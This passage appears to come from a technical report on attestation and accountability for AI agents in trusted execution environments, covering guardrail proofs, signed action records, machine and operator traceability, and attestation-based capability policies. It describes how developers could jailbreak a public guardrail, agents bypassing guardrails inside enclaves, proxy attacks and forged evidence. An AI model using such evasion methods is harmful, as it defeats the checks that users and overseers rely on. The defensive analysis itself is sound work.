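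A valid proof with Llama Guard would show that the check ran, but the check misses nearly half of the unsafe content. Loki did better, scoring 0.76 on false claims, where 1 is a perfect score.

Because the guardrail's code is public, dishonest developers can also practise jailbreaking it, or finding wording that gets harmful answers past it. Jin and colleagues imagine a financial news agent that misleads its users this way and still presents a valid proof every time.

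The private agent might also get around the guardrail by running commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts. That would remove much of the danger, but it would also rule out agents whose private part includes custom code.

The guardrail's model also ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each check to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, the service TEE_HEE also relied on. The report therefore shows that the wrapper requested a check and acted on the reply, but a user has to trust that OpenRouter ran the right model. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust outside services.

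A smaller weakness of the Telegram version is that the hash covers the answer but not the question, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine "No, that isn't safe" as the reply to a different question.

Even so, the system can catch a developer who advertises a guardrail but never runs it. Jin and colleagues recommend that users ask for proof of a guardrail that the research community considers good, since most people can't evaluate one themselves.

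### Signed records of actions

Showing what an agent has done over a month requires a record of its actions, not just a report about one answer. The agent's own software usually writes this record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) calls it an action evidence package. The package lists each action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. A signature makes later tampering detectable, but if the operator secretly swapped the model or turned off a safety filter, the software could write a false record and sign it correctly.

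Sokolov proposes tying each record to a hardware report that an independent verifier checks, following the division of roles in RFC 9334. When the agent finishes an action, its software hashes the outcome together with a fresh nonce. A TPM then signs this hash along with its registers, one of which holds a measurement of the model. The hardware's signature covers some parts of the record much better than others:

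| Part of the record | Who supplies it | What the TPM signs |
|---|---|---|
| Startup measurements | Startup software, step by step | The register values |
| Model version | Software that measures the model | The register with the model's hash |
| Outcome of the action | The agent's software | A hash of the outcome and the nonce |
| Action, authoriser, inputs and tool calls | The agent's software | Nothing directly |

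Sokolov compares the software's record to a crew's logbook and the hardware report to a sealed flight recorder. The comparison slightly overstates what the hardware report proves, because a flight recorder gets its data from the aircraft's instruments, whereas the TPM gets the hash of the outcome from the same software that writes the record. If that software recorded a coat order that never happened, the TPM would still sign the hash.

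The design can reveal a mismatch between a record that looks in order and the machine that produced it. Sokolov gives each action two verdicts, one on whether the record shows valid authorisation and one on whether the platform's state matches the operator's claim. An action could be "authorised" on a platform whose state is "contested", which would give an auditor reason to look more closely.

In a small experiment that Sokolov ran alone, the correct setup passed the check. The check reported a mismatch when he changed the model's measurement, and it rejected an old report as stale when he sent it in reply to a new nonce. It also rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine report. However, the TPM was simulated in software, the record was made up, and an arbitrary hash stood in for the model's. Sokolov describes the result as a demonstration of feasibility and makes no claim about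 real hardware.

A third party usually can't verify a record by running the model again, because a language model's output is often partly random. Sokolov notes that hardware differences can change the output even when the random numbers are the same.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common format for such records. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over its governance. According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE*, a record binds together the runtime environment, the software, the policies and the data classification. agentrust-io's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a description of the draft, also includes the model's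 components and a transcript of the agent's tool calls among the contents of a record.

The term "hardware-attested", which TRACE's backers apply to its records, must mean different things for different fields. The sample implementation supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs, which can sign measurements and configuration claims that they produce themselves. These chips can't detect whether a document is confidential or which tool an agent called, so software has to supply those fields, and the hardware can at most sign a hash of them.

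The sample implementation tries to make the software's part more trustworthy by enforcing policy at the point where the agent calls its tools. If measured code sits at that point and writes the transcript, a reviewer can read the code and judge how far to believe the transcript. But the transcript would leave out anything the agent did by another route. TRACE is still a version 0.1 draft, and the claims about what it can show come from the organisations behind it, not from independent tests.

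The shop that sold the coat has less need for signed action records because it has its own record of the order, which arrived over a connection whose key was in the agent's attestation report. Signed records are more useful to people who weren't part of the transaction, such as the agent's owner or a regulator. Those people would otherwise have to take the operator's word for what the agent did, or ask every shop it might have visited.

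## Tying the evidence to a machine, a place and an operator

Suppose an online shop discovers that an agent has placed 400 orders with stolen card numbers. The agent presented a valid attestation report before ordering, so the shop knows it was dealing with a genuine enclave, but it doesn't know whose, because the report contains no name. To find out, the shop would have to follow a chain of records from the agent's session to the enclave, then to the chip, the data centre, the cloud account and finally an accountable person or organisation.

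Different parties hold these records:

| Link | What ties the two ends together | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Session to enclave | A hash of the session's public key in the report | The shop, if it saved the report |
| Enclave to chip | The chip's signing key, or an identifier in its certificate | The shop, if it saved the report; the chipmaker issued the certificate |
| Chip to data centre | A registry entry, a signed ownership statement or a TPM certificate | The data centre's owner, or whoever runs the registry |
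| Data centre to cloud account | Launch records; on Google Cloud, also a hash in the report | The cloud company |
| Cloud account to person | Identity checks, contracts and payments | The cloud company and its bank |

The shop can often check the first two links by itself, but for the later ones it needs help from companies that may have no reason to give it.

### From the session to the enclave

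A session is one connection between the agent and the shop. As in the disk-key exchange, a hash of the enclave's public key ties the report to that connection. Phala does this with a protocol called RA-TLS, in which the enclave puts its report inside the certificate it presents when opening an encrypted connection. The other party can then check the key and the report together.

The link holds only while the private key stays in the enclave. Someone who stole the key could open connections from any computer, and the old report would seem to cover them. Short-lived keys and a new report for each session limit the damage. The link also extends only to the software that holds the key, and that software may just relay traffic.

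To use this link months later, the shop would need to store the public key that the agent used for each order, along with the report that covered that key. A log of only order numbers and network addresses won't connect the 400 orders to an enclave.

### From the enclave to the chip

An AMD report identifies one chip if the chip's own key signed it, but not if the cloud company has loaded its company-wide key. According to enclaive, a confidential computing company, AMD derives the company-wide key from a separate secret seed it keeps for each enrolled cloud company. A signature made with that key can therefore still tie a report to the cloud company.

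Whether a customer can identify the chip therefore depends on the cloud and the product. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* says that the chip's own key is used on Dedicated Hosts, which are servers reserved for one customer, and the company-wide key on shared servers. enclaive found that Azure and Google signed with the chip's own key. Google also keeps a copy of the chip's certificate on the virtual machine, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. If the fraudulent agent ran on a shared AWS server, the shop might be unable to tell which server it was, although AWS could presumably work it out from its launch records.

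Intel's evidence comes with a certificate that contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that this number is unique to the processor and that every TDX guest can read it. A service could use it to recognise a server that returns a week later.

### Why the evidence doesn't say where the chip is

None of these identifiers shows where a machine is. A report covers the processor's model, its firmware and the software it loaded, all of which would be the same anywhere. Even a measurement of Google's own firmware doesn't show that a machine is at Google, because Google publishes the firmware files. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that anyone can run those files in a basement and get the same measurement.

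The location matters because a TEE offers much less protection against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to obtain keys. With those keys, they could produce valid evidence for AI workloads running without any TEE protection. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies responded that such physical attacks fall outside what their products are meant to prevent.

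The Ritual employee reviewed how blockchain networks that rely on TEEs responded to TEE.fail and a related attack, and found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. These networks seem to have concluded that a valid attestation report is not enough to accept an unknown operator.

An operator can also present one machine's evidence as another's, much as a host can pass off another server's GPU report as its own. Rezabek and colleagues call this a proxy attack. In their version, the TEE report comes from a server in the operator's possession and the TPM report from a server in a reputable data centre. A shared nonce doesn't prevent either substitution.

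Chipmakers alone can't establish where a chip is, because they don't control where customers install it, so someone who knows the location has to vouch for it.

### Google's host registry

The simplest way to vouch for a machine is to publish a list. Google now has a public registry of its Intel TDX servers, and Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial for customers, describes how to use it:

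1. The verifier checks the TDX report in the usual way, including the nonce.
2. It takes the PPID from the certificate and looks it up in the registry. The tutorial's sample entry gives a location, "us-central1", and the time when Google last provisioned the server's attestation certificates, which was 17 February 2026.
3. It hashes the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance ID together, and compares the result with the MROWNER field in the report. A project is the unit in which Google groups a customer's cloud resources.

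Step 2 ties the chip to a Google data centre, and step 3 ties the enclave to a customer's project. An outsider has to get the project number and the other details from the agent, but a false number would produce the wrong hash.

Both steps rely on Google. The sample entry shows only that Google had the server in February. A shop that looked it up in October would have to assume that Google removes entries when servers leave. Since software sets MROWNER, the hash is a statement by Google, not Intel, about Google's customer. If a customer ran the server's hypervisor, they could presumably enter somebody else's project number.

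Flashbots has built the registry lookup into its verification software so that users can tell a Google data centre from "potentially someone's basement". It would still prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

A registry lookup identifies the server but reveals nothing about the hypervisor running on it. Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds evidence from a TPM certified by the cloud company. The verifier then has one report that traces back to Intel and another to the cloud company, and checks that both come from the same machine.

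Rezabek and colleagues assume that the cloud company's software may be malicious but that nobody will tamper with the hardware in its buildings. They reason that a cloud company that attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This is plausible for a large company with many customers, but less so for a rogue employee.

In an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the provider runs the hypervisor and supplies a software TPM. The TPM and the TDX hardware both record how the guest started, so some of their registers overlap. For example, the TDX register RTMR1 corresponds to TPM registers 2 to 5, which cover the kernel and its startup settings. If the two records disagree, they came from different machines. The values can't be compared directly because several TPM registers correspond to a single TDX register, so software in the guest may have to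 recompute them from the startup log. That software can also make the comparison itself and send the verifier only a yes or no, which keeps the details of the platform private.

Agreement between the records proves less than disagreement does, because two machines that start the same image can have the same measurements, and the provider controls both the software TPM and its certificates. Rezabek and colleagues accept that in this setting the result depends on the provider's honesty.

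DCEA gives stronger guarantees on a bare-metal server, where the provider owns the machine and someone else runs the hypervisor:

1. The server starts with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, which measures the firmware, the kernel and the software TPM into registers 17 and 18 of a physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM creates a signing key and locks it to those register values. If the host later starts with different software, the TPM won't use the key.
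3. The guest puts a hash of the signing key's public half in its TDX report.
4. The verifier sends fresh nonces and asks for both reports. It checks that the TDX report contains the right key hash, that the nonces match, that the overlapping registers agree, and that one certificate chain leads to Intel and the other to the provider.

If an operator ran the guest in a garage and forwarded TPM reports from a rented server, the key hash should reveal this, because the guest's report would refer to a different key from the rented server's. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, which explains the design, adds that a verifier can set a time limit for the answers, because relaying messages between distant machines adds delay.

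Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's bare-metal TDX servers and describe its overhead as practical. They also formally prove that the protocol behaves like an ideal TEE that can attest to its location, even if the host's software is malicious. The proof assumes that the data centre is physically secure, the TPMs are genuine and the certificates were issued correctly, so it doesn't cover an insider who opens a server.

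Few customers could use DCEA today. The provider has to expose a TPM and, on bare metal, support the measured startup in step 1, which adds work and may reveal details of its platform. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the run-time registers that the comparison needs. On Azure, the TPM measurements cover different components from the hardware report, so a verifier cannot match the two. Phala's software does use a related combination on Google Cloud, collecting both a TDX report and one from Google's software TPM.

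### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel has proposed a lighter method, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). The cloud company or another fleet manager, rather than Intel, signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner.

The method uses two identifiers. Each processor has a permanent one, and each complete machine generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID) when it first starts. The owner can replace the PIID by resetting the machine. Flashbots describes the process like this:

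1. The cloud company records the permanent identifiers of the processors in its inventory.
2. A new machine generates its PIID. Intel signs a manifest that ties the PIID to the processors inside.
3. The cloud company confirms that those processors are in its inventory and signs a POE for the PIID.
4. When a guest on that machine attests, the hardware includes the PIID in the evidence. The verifier looks for a POE with the same PIID and adds the owner's name to its result.

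*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft still in progress, defines the format for these endorsements. The owner's name should be an internet domain that the owner controls, such as azure.microsoft.com, although a registered company identifier is also allowed. The verifier passes the name on without assessing it. The signer and the owner can be different organisations, so a relying party has to decide which signers to trust and whether to accept a signer that is not the owner.

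An endorsement can easily remain valid after it stops being true. The draft provides no way to cancel a single POE, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. The example in the draft runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. If the cloud company sold that server in June 2027 and forgot to reset it, the buyer could present evidence in the cloud company's name for up to four more years.

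A reset would prevent this, because the machine would generate a new PIID and the old POE would no longer match any machine. The company could also revoke the certificate used to sign the POE, but this would invalidate every other POE signed with it. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to give POEs short lifetimes and renew them alongside Intel's security updates.

POEs also reduce privacy. Anyone who receives a PIID can recognise the same machine across many attestations, and the POE identifies the machine's owner. Bronk and colleagues leave issuers to decide whether they can accept this.

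Adoption has barely begun. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements* on Intel's support forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts machine identities, an early step in the process. The Ritual employee expects hosting companies to wait until Intel builds endorsements into the evidence itself, because anything they set up earlier might have to be replaced.

### The Proof of Cloud registry

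Some hosting companies can't or won't sign endorsements. The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a registry in which outsiders vouch for these companies' machines instead. The registry links hardware identifiers from Intel and AMD machines to the facilities that house them. According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, several members check and sign every entry, and no group can approve or alter one alone.

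The alliance plans three levels of assurance. At level 1, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. Level 2 would add TPM evidence in the style of DCEA, and level 3 would monitor machines continuously. When the Ritual employee assessed the project, only level 1 was running, and the public registry had no interface for relying parties to query.

Level 1 needs no cooperation from Intel or AMD. But witnesses have to check each processor separately, which would be unworkable for a company with hundreds of thousands of them. They can also confirm only where a machine was on the day they checked, and its owner could move it afterwards.

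### What each approach leaves to trust

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach compared DCEA with POE in *Mind the Gap*, a paper for the SysTEX 2026 workshop, and concluded that neither is enough alone. POE is easier to adopt but doesn't cover the host's software, so a malicious hypervisor on a properly endorsed server could still watch how a guest behaves and infer some of its secrets. DCEA measures the hypervisor but requires much deeper changes to the platform.

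They think POE may be enough for an ordinary cloud customer, who has a contract with the provider and can sue. DCEA's extra checks matter more when the people who own the server, run the hypervisor and deploy the workload are strangers to one another. Rezabek helped design DCEA, so this isn't an independent comparison, but they are candid about its drawbacks.

| Approach | Who vouches for the place | Checks the host's software? | State in 2026 | Trust that remains |
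|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Google | No | In use | Google keeps the list current and guards its servers |
| DCEA | The provider, through TPM certificates | Yes, on bare metal | Prototype | The provider's physical security and certificates |
| POE | The machine's owner, or a company acting for it | No | Draft format and a first tool | The owner's inventory and its habit of resetting machines |
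| Proof of Cloud registry | Several alliance members | Not at level 1 | Level 1 only | The witnesses, and nobody having moved the machine since |

All four approaches are vulnerable to a dishonest data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe an operator that removes an endorsed machine without resetting it and lets an accomplice run it elsewhere. The machine would keep producing evidence in the operator's name until the endorsement expired or someone corrected the inventory. None of the four approaches would reveal a second, undeclared enclave that never attests.

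### Evidence of location

A machine's owner may have data centres in thirty countries, and some relying parties care which one they are dealing with. They usually infer the location from a network address, which a VPN can disguise. Krishnan (2026) proposes a standard called V-PEA that instead uses a location sensor attached to the server, such as a satellite receiver or a mobile-network modem.

Suppose the sensor reports a position in Frankfurt, accurate to 20 metres. Software on the server hashes the coordinates and combines the result with the relying party's nonce, the time, the TPM's public key and a hash of the program that manages the workloads' identities. The TPM signs the combination together with its registers. If someone changed the coordinates afterwards, or attached them to another server's evidence, the verifier's check would fail.

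An operator that doesn't want to reveal its exact position can send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the coordinates lie inside an agreed boundary, such as Germany, without disclosing them.

The signature protects the position from later changes, but the TPM can't check whether the position was correct when it was signed. Krishnan assumes that the verifier has established the sensor's integrity in some other way, for example through a hardware inventory. If someone fed the satellite receiver false signals, the TPM would sign a false position. A mobile network can provide separate evidence by signing a statement of where it observed the modem. However, the network signs only the location, not the TPM's key, so its signature alone doesn't show which server the modem belongs to.

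V-PEA is an early draft that expires on 24 November 2026. It extends only to the program that manages identities and leaves the link from that program to an individual workload, such as an agent, to other standards.

### The manufacturers' keys

A verifier that accepts a TDX report relies on Intel at several steps. Intel's hardware produces the raw report. An SGX enclave that Intel wrote signs it, a second Intel enclave certifies the first enclave's key, and Intel issues the certificate for the second. Rezabek and colleagues treat all of this as a single root of trust, and DCEA doesn't try to guard against a backdoor in Intel's microcode. The provider's TPM could show that a server is in Google's building, but it couldn't rule out such a backdoor.

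AMD's company-wide keys raise a similar issue. AMD derives them from seeds it holds, so anyone who stole a cloud company's seed could presumably sign reports that looked like that company's own.

A government might also exploit this dependence. The Ritual employee imagines one ordering a cloud company to hand over an enclave's encrypted data and a chipmaker to hand over the chip's keys. The government could open the enclave only with both. The essay presents the chipmaker's part as speculation, and there is no public evidence that it has happened.

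Using several operators reduces some of these risks and increases others. If five operators in different countries run the same workload, a single honest one can notice that another has tampered with the results. But all five hold the workload's secrets, and any one could leak them.

To reduce the reliance on manufacturers, researchers hope to use chips whose designs outsiders can inspect and whose keys come from random variations in the silicon, so no factory has to install them. The Ritual employee describes one such effort as a four-year programme and thinks the finished hardware is years away. Apple takes the opposite approach and controls the hardware, setup and software of the servers behind its own AI service. This leaves fewer companies to trust, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach say independent outsiders can't verify the result.

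### From the cloud account to a person

In the best case, the shop with the 400 fraudulent orders saved the report, the agent ran on an Intel server listed in Google's registry, and the agent supplied a project number that matches the hash in MROWNER. The shop then knows which company owns the server and which customer project the agent ran in. But it can't look up the customer's name from the project number, and Google would probably want a legal order before disclosing it.

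A POE wouldn't help the shop identify the agent's operator, because it names the machine's owner, not the customer who rented the machine. If the operator ran the agent on their own server, the POE could name them, but they would probably have signed it themselves, so the shop would have no reason to believe it.

Google's records might also lead to the wrong person. The account could belong to a reseller with thousands of customers, or to a shell company. A thief could have taken over a customer's account, or the agent could have paid a stranger to open one. A company identifier leads at best to an organisation, and the organisation would then have to work out which employee started the agent.

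A verified legal identity has to come from someone who checks a passport or a company register and keeps the result with the account, either by choice or because customer identification rules require it. An enclave could put a hash of that record in the report the chip signs, but the signature would not show that the identity is genuine, because the chip would also sign the hash of a forged passport.

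## How a service can refuse capabilities on attestation evidence

A capability is anything a service can grant or withhold, such as a key, a tool, a credential or computing power. A service can require an agent to attest before granting one, and refuse if the evidence is insufficient. It can also consider what it knows about the agent's operator, the person or organisation responsible for the agent.

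Suppose a shopping agent asks a payment company for permission to spend $90 on a coat. The request goes through four stages:

1. The verifier checks the agent's evidence against an appraisal policy, which is a list of rules about what to accept. The rules might require a valid signature, debugging turned off and recent firmware.
2. The verifier signs a short result that states what it found.
3. The payment company applies its own policy to the result. For payments up to $100, it might require recognised software and a verified customer.
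4. The company either issues a credential that lets the agent spend $90 in the next few minutes, or refuses.

Different people can write the verifier's policy, which covers machines, and the company's policy, which covers payments. Under RFC 9334, the relying party assumes by default that an agent doesn't comply, so an agent without an attestation result gets nothing that the company's policy protects.

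A good attestation result may not be enough to grant access either. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that allows only its own laptops onto its network, although every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer would pass the same checks.

### The passport and background-check routes

The payment company can get the attestation result in either of the two ways described in RFC 9334. The agent can present a signed result from the verifier (the passport model), or the company can forward the agent's evidence to the verifier (the background-check model).

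If the agent visits 20 shops in ten minutes, the verifier appraises it once under the passport model and 20 times with background checks. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) lists this extra load and the delay for each shop as drawbacks of background checks. It also notes that the evidence passes through the shop. That evidence could include a chip identifier that the agent's operator would rather keep private.

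A passport, however, can go out of date. If the verifier signs one at 12:00, it won't reflect a firmware flaw reported to the verifier at 12:05.

Voit and colleagues propose a combination of the two models:

1. The verifier gives the agent a signed result and renews it at a known interval.
2. When the agent contacts a shop, the shop sends a nonce.
3. The agent's TEE signs the nonce together with a hash of the result.
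4. The shop checks that this signature comes from the environment that the verifier appraised, and works out how much time has passed since. If the gap is too long or uncertain, the shop treats the agent as if the verifier had made no claims about it.

The verifier does one appraisal per interval, and each shop still gets a fresh signature from the agent's environment. But that signature doesn't show whether a flaw has been published since the verifier signed its result, so the interval has to be short.

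### Graded results in AR4SI

A shop that accepts agents on AMD, Intel and AWS hardware needs attestation results it can compare. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, or AR4SI, is a draft internet standard that defines a common scale. The current version dates from May 2026 and expires on 19 November. Its sections on privacy and security contain only placeholder text.

AR4SI has eight claims, which cover the agent's configuration, executables, file system, hardware, individual identity, memory, storage and data sources. The verifier gives each claim a score in one of four tiers:

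- **None (-1 to 1):** the verifier draws no conclusion, perhaps because it lacks evidence or has malfunctioned.
- **Affirming (2 to 31):** the verifier supports the claim.
- **Warning (32 to 95):** the verifier has found a reason for caution.
- **Contraindicated (96 to 127):** the verifier considers the agent untrustworthy in this respect.

Scores of -2 and below are for reasons the standard doesn't define. When several scores fit, the verifier has to report one from the worst tier among them. For example, a genuine AMD chip with flawed firmware could get a 2 for being genuine, but it gets a 32 because of the flaw.

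Voit and colleagues suggest that a service admit an agent if every claim the service requires is affirming and no claim it treats as disqualifying is contraindicated. The service can also admit an agent only to a restricted area or limit how many requests the agent makes.

Two of the claims bear directly on sealed environments:

| Claim | Score | Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| configuration | 2 | Affirming | Known and approved settings |
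| configuration | 3 | Affirming | No known vulnerabilities |
| configuration | 32 | Warning | Known vulnerabilities |
| configuration | 36 | Warning | The verifier can't see some settings that matter for security |
| configuration | 96 | Contraindicated | Unacceptable vulnerabilities |
| runtime-opaque | 2 | Affirming | Encrypted in a TEE and hidden from the operating system, the hypervisor and other programs |
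| runtime-opaque | 32 | Warning | Hidden from other programs and virtual machines, but not from the machine's operator |
| runtime-opaque | 96 | Contraindicated | Unacceptably visible on the physical host |

The current draft still scores opacity to the machine's operator as favourable, which makes sense for a service that is about to send a secret that the operator shouldn't read. But opacity to the verifier counts against the agent, since settings the verifier can't see get a score of 36.

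The draft could lead a service to assume that a virtual machine's memory is hidden from its host when debugging has exposed it. An appendix lists runtime-opaque as "implicit in signature" for confidential virtual machines, and the draft tells services to treat implicit claims as present even if the verifier omits them. But an SEV-SNP machine with debugging on also produces validly signed reports, even though its host can read its memory. A careful verifier would check the debug bit and then state the runtime-opaque score explicitly.

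### Why traceability needs its own test

Suppose a service requires affirming scores for hardware, executables and runtime-opaque, and two agents apply:

- A bank's assistant runs on an ordinary virtual machine. The bank has a contract with the service. The cloud company can read the machine's memory, so runtime-opaque scores 32 at best.
- A trading agent runs well-known code in an enclave, and nobody knows who started it. It scores 2 for hardware, 3 for executables and 2 for runtime-opaque.

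The service admits the anonymous agent and turns away the bank.

Treating a runtime-opaque score of 2 as a bad sign wouldn't fix this. The bank might move its assistant to a confidential virtual machine to protect its customers, and the service would then refuse it. The score shows whether the machine's operator can read the memory, which has little to do with whether anyone is accountable for the agent.

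None of AR4SI's other claims identifies the agent's operator. The closest is instance-identity, which shows whether the verifier recognises this particular environment. The draft also lists five kinds of identity that an agent's environment might prove: the chip's vendor, the specific hardware, the software build, the software's developer and the individual instance. A service could look up the instance in its customer records and get the operator's name from there.

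A service that cares about traceability therefore has to add a test of its own. One way would be to have each customer prove their identity when they open an account and give them an account key. Before the agent's first request, the customer uses that key to sign the public key in the agent's attestation report. The service then applies this rule:

**grant access = required claims affirming AND result recent AND a verified customer has signed the agent's key**

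The anonymous trading agent fails the last condition. A customer could sign for a stranger's agent, but the service would still know whom to hold responsible. To admit the bank as well, the service would have to stop requiring the runtime-opaque claim wherever it isn't sending a secret.

Sokolov separates the same two questions by giving one verdict on authorisation and another on the platform. For the platform, he provisionally maps an affirming result to "attested" and a warning or contraindicated result to "contested", and treats "none" as inconclusive.

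### Key release with Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs packaged programs in confidential virtual machines. Its Trustee software checks their evidence and releases secrets to them. Suppose a company has put an encrypted AI model on a rented server and keeps the key in Trustee. The exchange, as the *KBS Attestation Protocol* and Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* describe it, goes like this:

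1. Software in the virtual machine contacts Trustee's key broker and states which type of TEE it runs on.
2. The broker replies with a nonce and a cookie that identifies the session.
3. As in the disk-key exchange, the virtual machine answers with a hardware report that covers the nonce and a fresh public key.
4. The broker forwards the report to Trustee's attestation service, which checks it and returns a signed token with AR4SI scores. The processor and the GPU each get their own set.
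5. The virtual machine asks for the model key by its path, which works much like a file name.
6. The broker applies its own policy to the token and the path. If the policy allows the request, the broker encrypts the model key for the enclave and sends it.

The virtual machine can reuse the cookie or the token for later requests, so it doesn't have to attest again for every secret. It can also present the token to outside services as a passport.

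Who gets the model key depends heavily on the broker's policy. Confidential Containers' *Policies* describes four built-in policies, including one that allows every request and one that refuses every request. The default releases secrets to any real TEE, with no guarantee about the software inside. NVIDIA's customer guide, *Attestation*, describes the default as refusing anyone who hasn't presented valid TEE evidence. Both descriptions are accurate, but a customer who read only NVIDIA's might not realise that the default would give the key to an unknown program in a stranger's TEE.

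The fourth built-in policy requires an affirming result. Customers can also write their own rules and apply different ones to different secrets. In one of the project's examples, secrets filed under "red" go only to SEV-SNP machines and those under "blue" only to TDX machines.

Anyone writing such a rule should check what the scores mean. The project's guide says that an executables score of 2 covers approved programs loaded during startup. In the current AR4SI draft, a score of 3 means that, and 2 also covers approved programs loaded afterwards. A service that relied on the draft's definition could wrongly believe that the verifier had checked software loaded after startup.

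The broker's policy can also check settings that the host supplied when the machine started and that the hardware report covers. Confidential Containers suggests using them to give each machine an identifier or a class. The settings could include an operator's name, but the host could write any name there, so the service would also need the operator's signature.

The broker itself needs protection because by default it stores secrets as files on its machine. An administrator of that machine could copy the model key without attestation. Confidential Containers recommends running Trustee somewhere trusted, such as a local server or another enclave.

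### Why the capability must have no other source

Refusing to release the model key works only if the broker has the only copy of the key, with no backup on another server, and every copy of the weights is encrypted. If the model is open-weight, an agent that the broker refuses can download it.

Other capabilities vary in how easily an agent can get them elsewhere. A hospital may be the only source of its patients' records, so its refusal is effective. A payment company can refuse to let an agent spend from accounts the company manages, but the agent may have its own cryptocurrency wallet or a list of stolen cards. A cloud company controls only its own machines, so an agent refused by nine out of ten clouds can rent from the tenth.

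An anonymous agent can also go through an intermediary. If an approved agent rents computing power and lets the anonymous one use it, the cloud company sees only the approved agent's evidence. The company could reduce this problem, but not end it, by making customers responsible for resale and limiting how much each can rent.

A service has more control over a capability that it creates itself. In software from Edgeless Systems, a coordinator issues certificates to confidential virtual machines only after checking that their launch configuration is on a permitted list. If the other programs in that system accept only those certificates, an agent that the coordinator refuses cannot get a valid one elsewhere.

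### A policy for five agents

Suppose one company offers public search, private customer data, payments, model weights and computing power. Five agents apply. The agent with no evidence also has no account, and the one with outdated firmware has known code and a known operator. Their results might look like this:

| Agent | hardware | executables | runtime-opaque | Known operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
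| Known code and operator | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Known operator, unknown code | 2 | 33 | 2 | Yes |
| Known code, unknown operator | 2 | 3 | 2 | No |
| No evidence | None | None | None | No |
| Outdated firmware | 32 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

An AR4SI score of 33 for executables is a warning that the memory contains software the verifier doesn't recognise. An agent running known code gets the same AR4SI scores whether or not its operator is known.

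No standard says what each agent should get. The company could reasonably decide like this:

| Capability | Known code and operator | Known operator, unknown code | Known code, unknown operator | No evidence | Outdated firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public search | Yes. The results are public. | Yes. The code learns nothing secret. | Yes, at a limited rate. Nobody answers for overuse. | Yes, at the lowest rate. One person could be running thousands of copies. | Yes. The flaw puts no secret at risk. |
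| Private data | Yes, if the customer agreed. Reviewers know how the code handles it. | Only the operator's own data. The code could send it anywhere. | No. The operator might be able to open the server. | No. The host may be able to read it. | No. An attacker might use the flaw to read it. |
| Payments | Yes, up to $100. The operator covers losses. | Yes, up to $20. The operator covers losses, but the code may make mistakes. | No. Nobody would repay a fraud. | No. Nobody would repay a fraud. | Only if the operator confirms each one. Someone may have stolen the agent's key. |
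| Model weights | Yes, under contract. The code keeps them in the enclave. | No. The code could upload them. | No. The operator could attack the hardware, and there is nobody to sue. | No. The host could copy them. | No. Nobody could undo a leak. |
| New computing power | Yes, within a quota. The operator pays and can be called to stop it. | Yes, within a small quota. The operator answers for what the code does. | No. The agent could copy itself with nobody to answer for the copies. | No. The agent could copy itself with nobody to answer for the copies. | One updated machine, to replace the old one. |

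The company is stricter about model weights than about payments because an operator can repay stolen money but can't undo the copying of a model. It is fairly relaxed about renting computers to known customers who run unknown code, since cloud companies do this every day.

The hardest decision is whether to give private data to known code run by an unknown operator. If the enclave is secure, the code will protect the data no matter who started it. But someone who owns the server can attack the hardware, as TEE.fail showed. Good evidence that the machine is in a well-guarded data centre could justify sharing the data. Similarly, proof that a trusted guardrail ran could justify a higher payment limit for unknown code.

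The agent with no evidence might be honest, since most home computers can't attest. If it came with a verified customer's account, the company could allow small payments, because the customer would cover the losses. The company would still withhold model weights, because the agent's host might be able to read them.

### What a five-minute credential limits

An attestation result describes an agent at one moment, but a credential based on it may stay valid long afterwards. Suppose the payment company issues a five-minute credential at 12:00 and ties it to the agent's key. At 12:01 a thief copies the key and starts placing two fraudulent orders a minute. The credential expires at 12:05, after eight orders. Renewing it requires a new report from the enclave that covers a new key, which the thief can't get from outside.

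If the company had issued a 90-day key, the thief would have almost 129,600 minutes to use it and could place about 259,000 orders. Somebody would probably notice long before the key expired, but the company would be depending on that.

A five-minute credential can leave the company exposed for more than five minutes if the result behind it is old. Suppose the company accepts passports up to ten minutes old. An agent passes its appraisal at 12:00, its firmware becomes unacceptable at 12:01, and at 12:10 it uses the passport to get a five-minute credential. It keeps its access until 12:15, so the limit is the sum of the two periods:

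**longest exposure = oldest accepted result + credential lifetime = 10 + 5 = 15 minutes**

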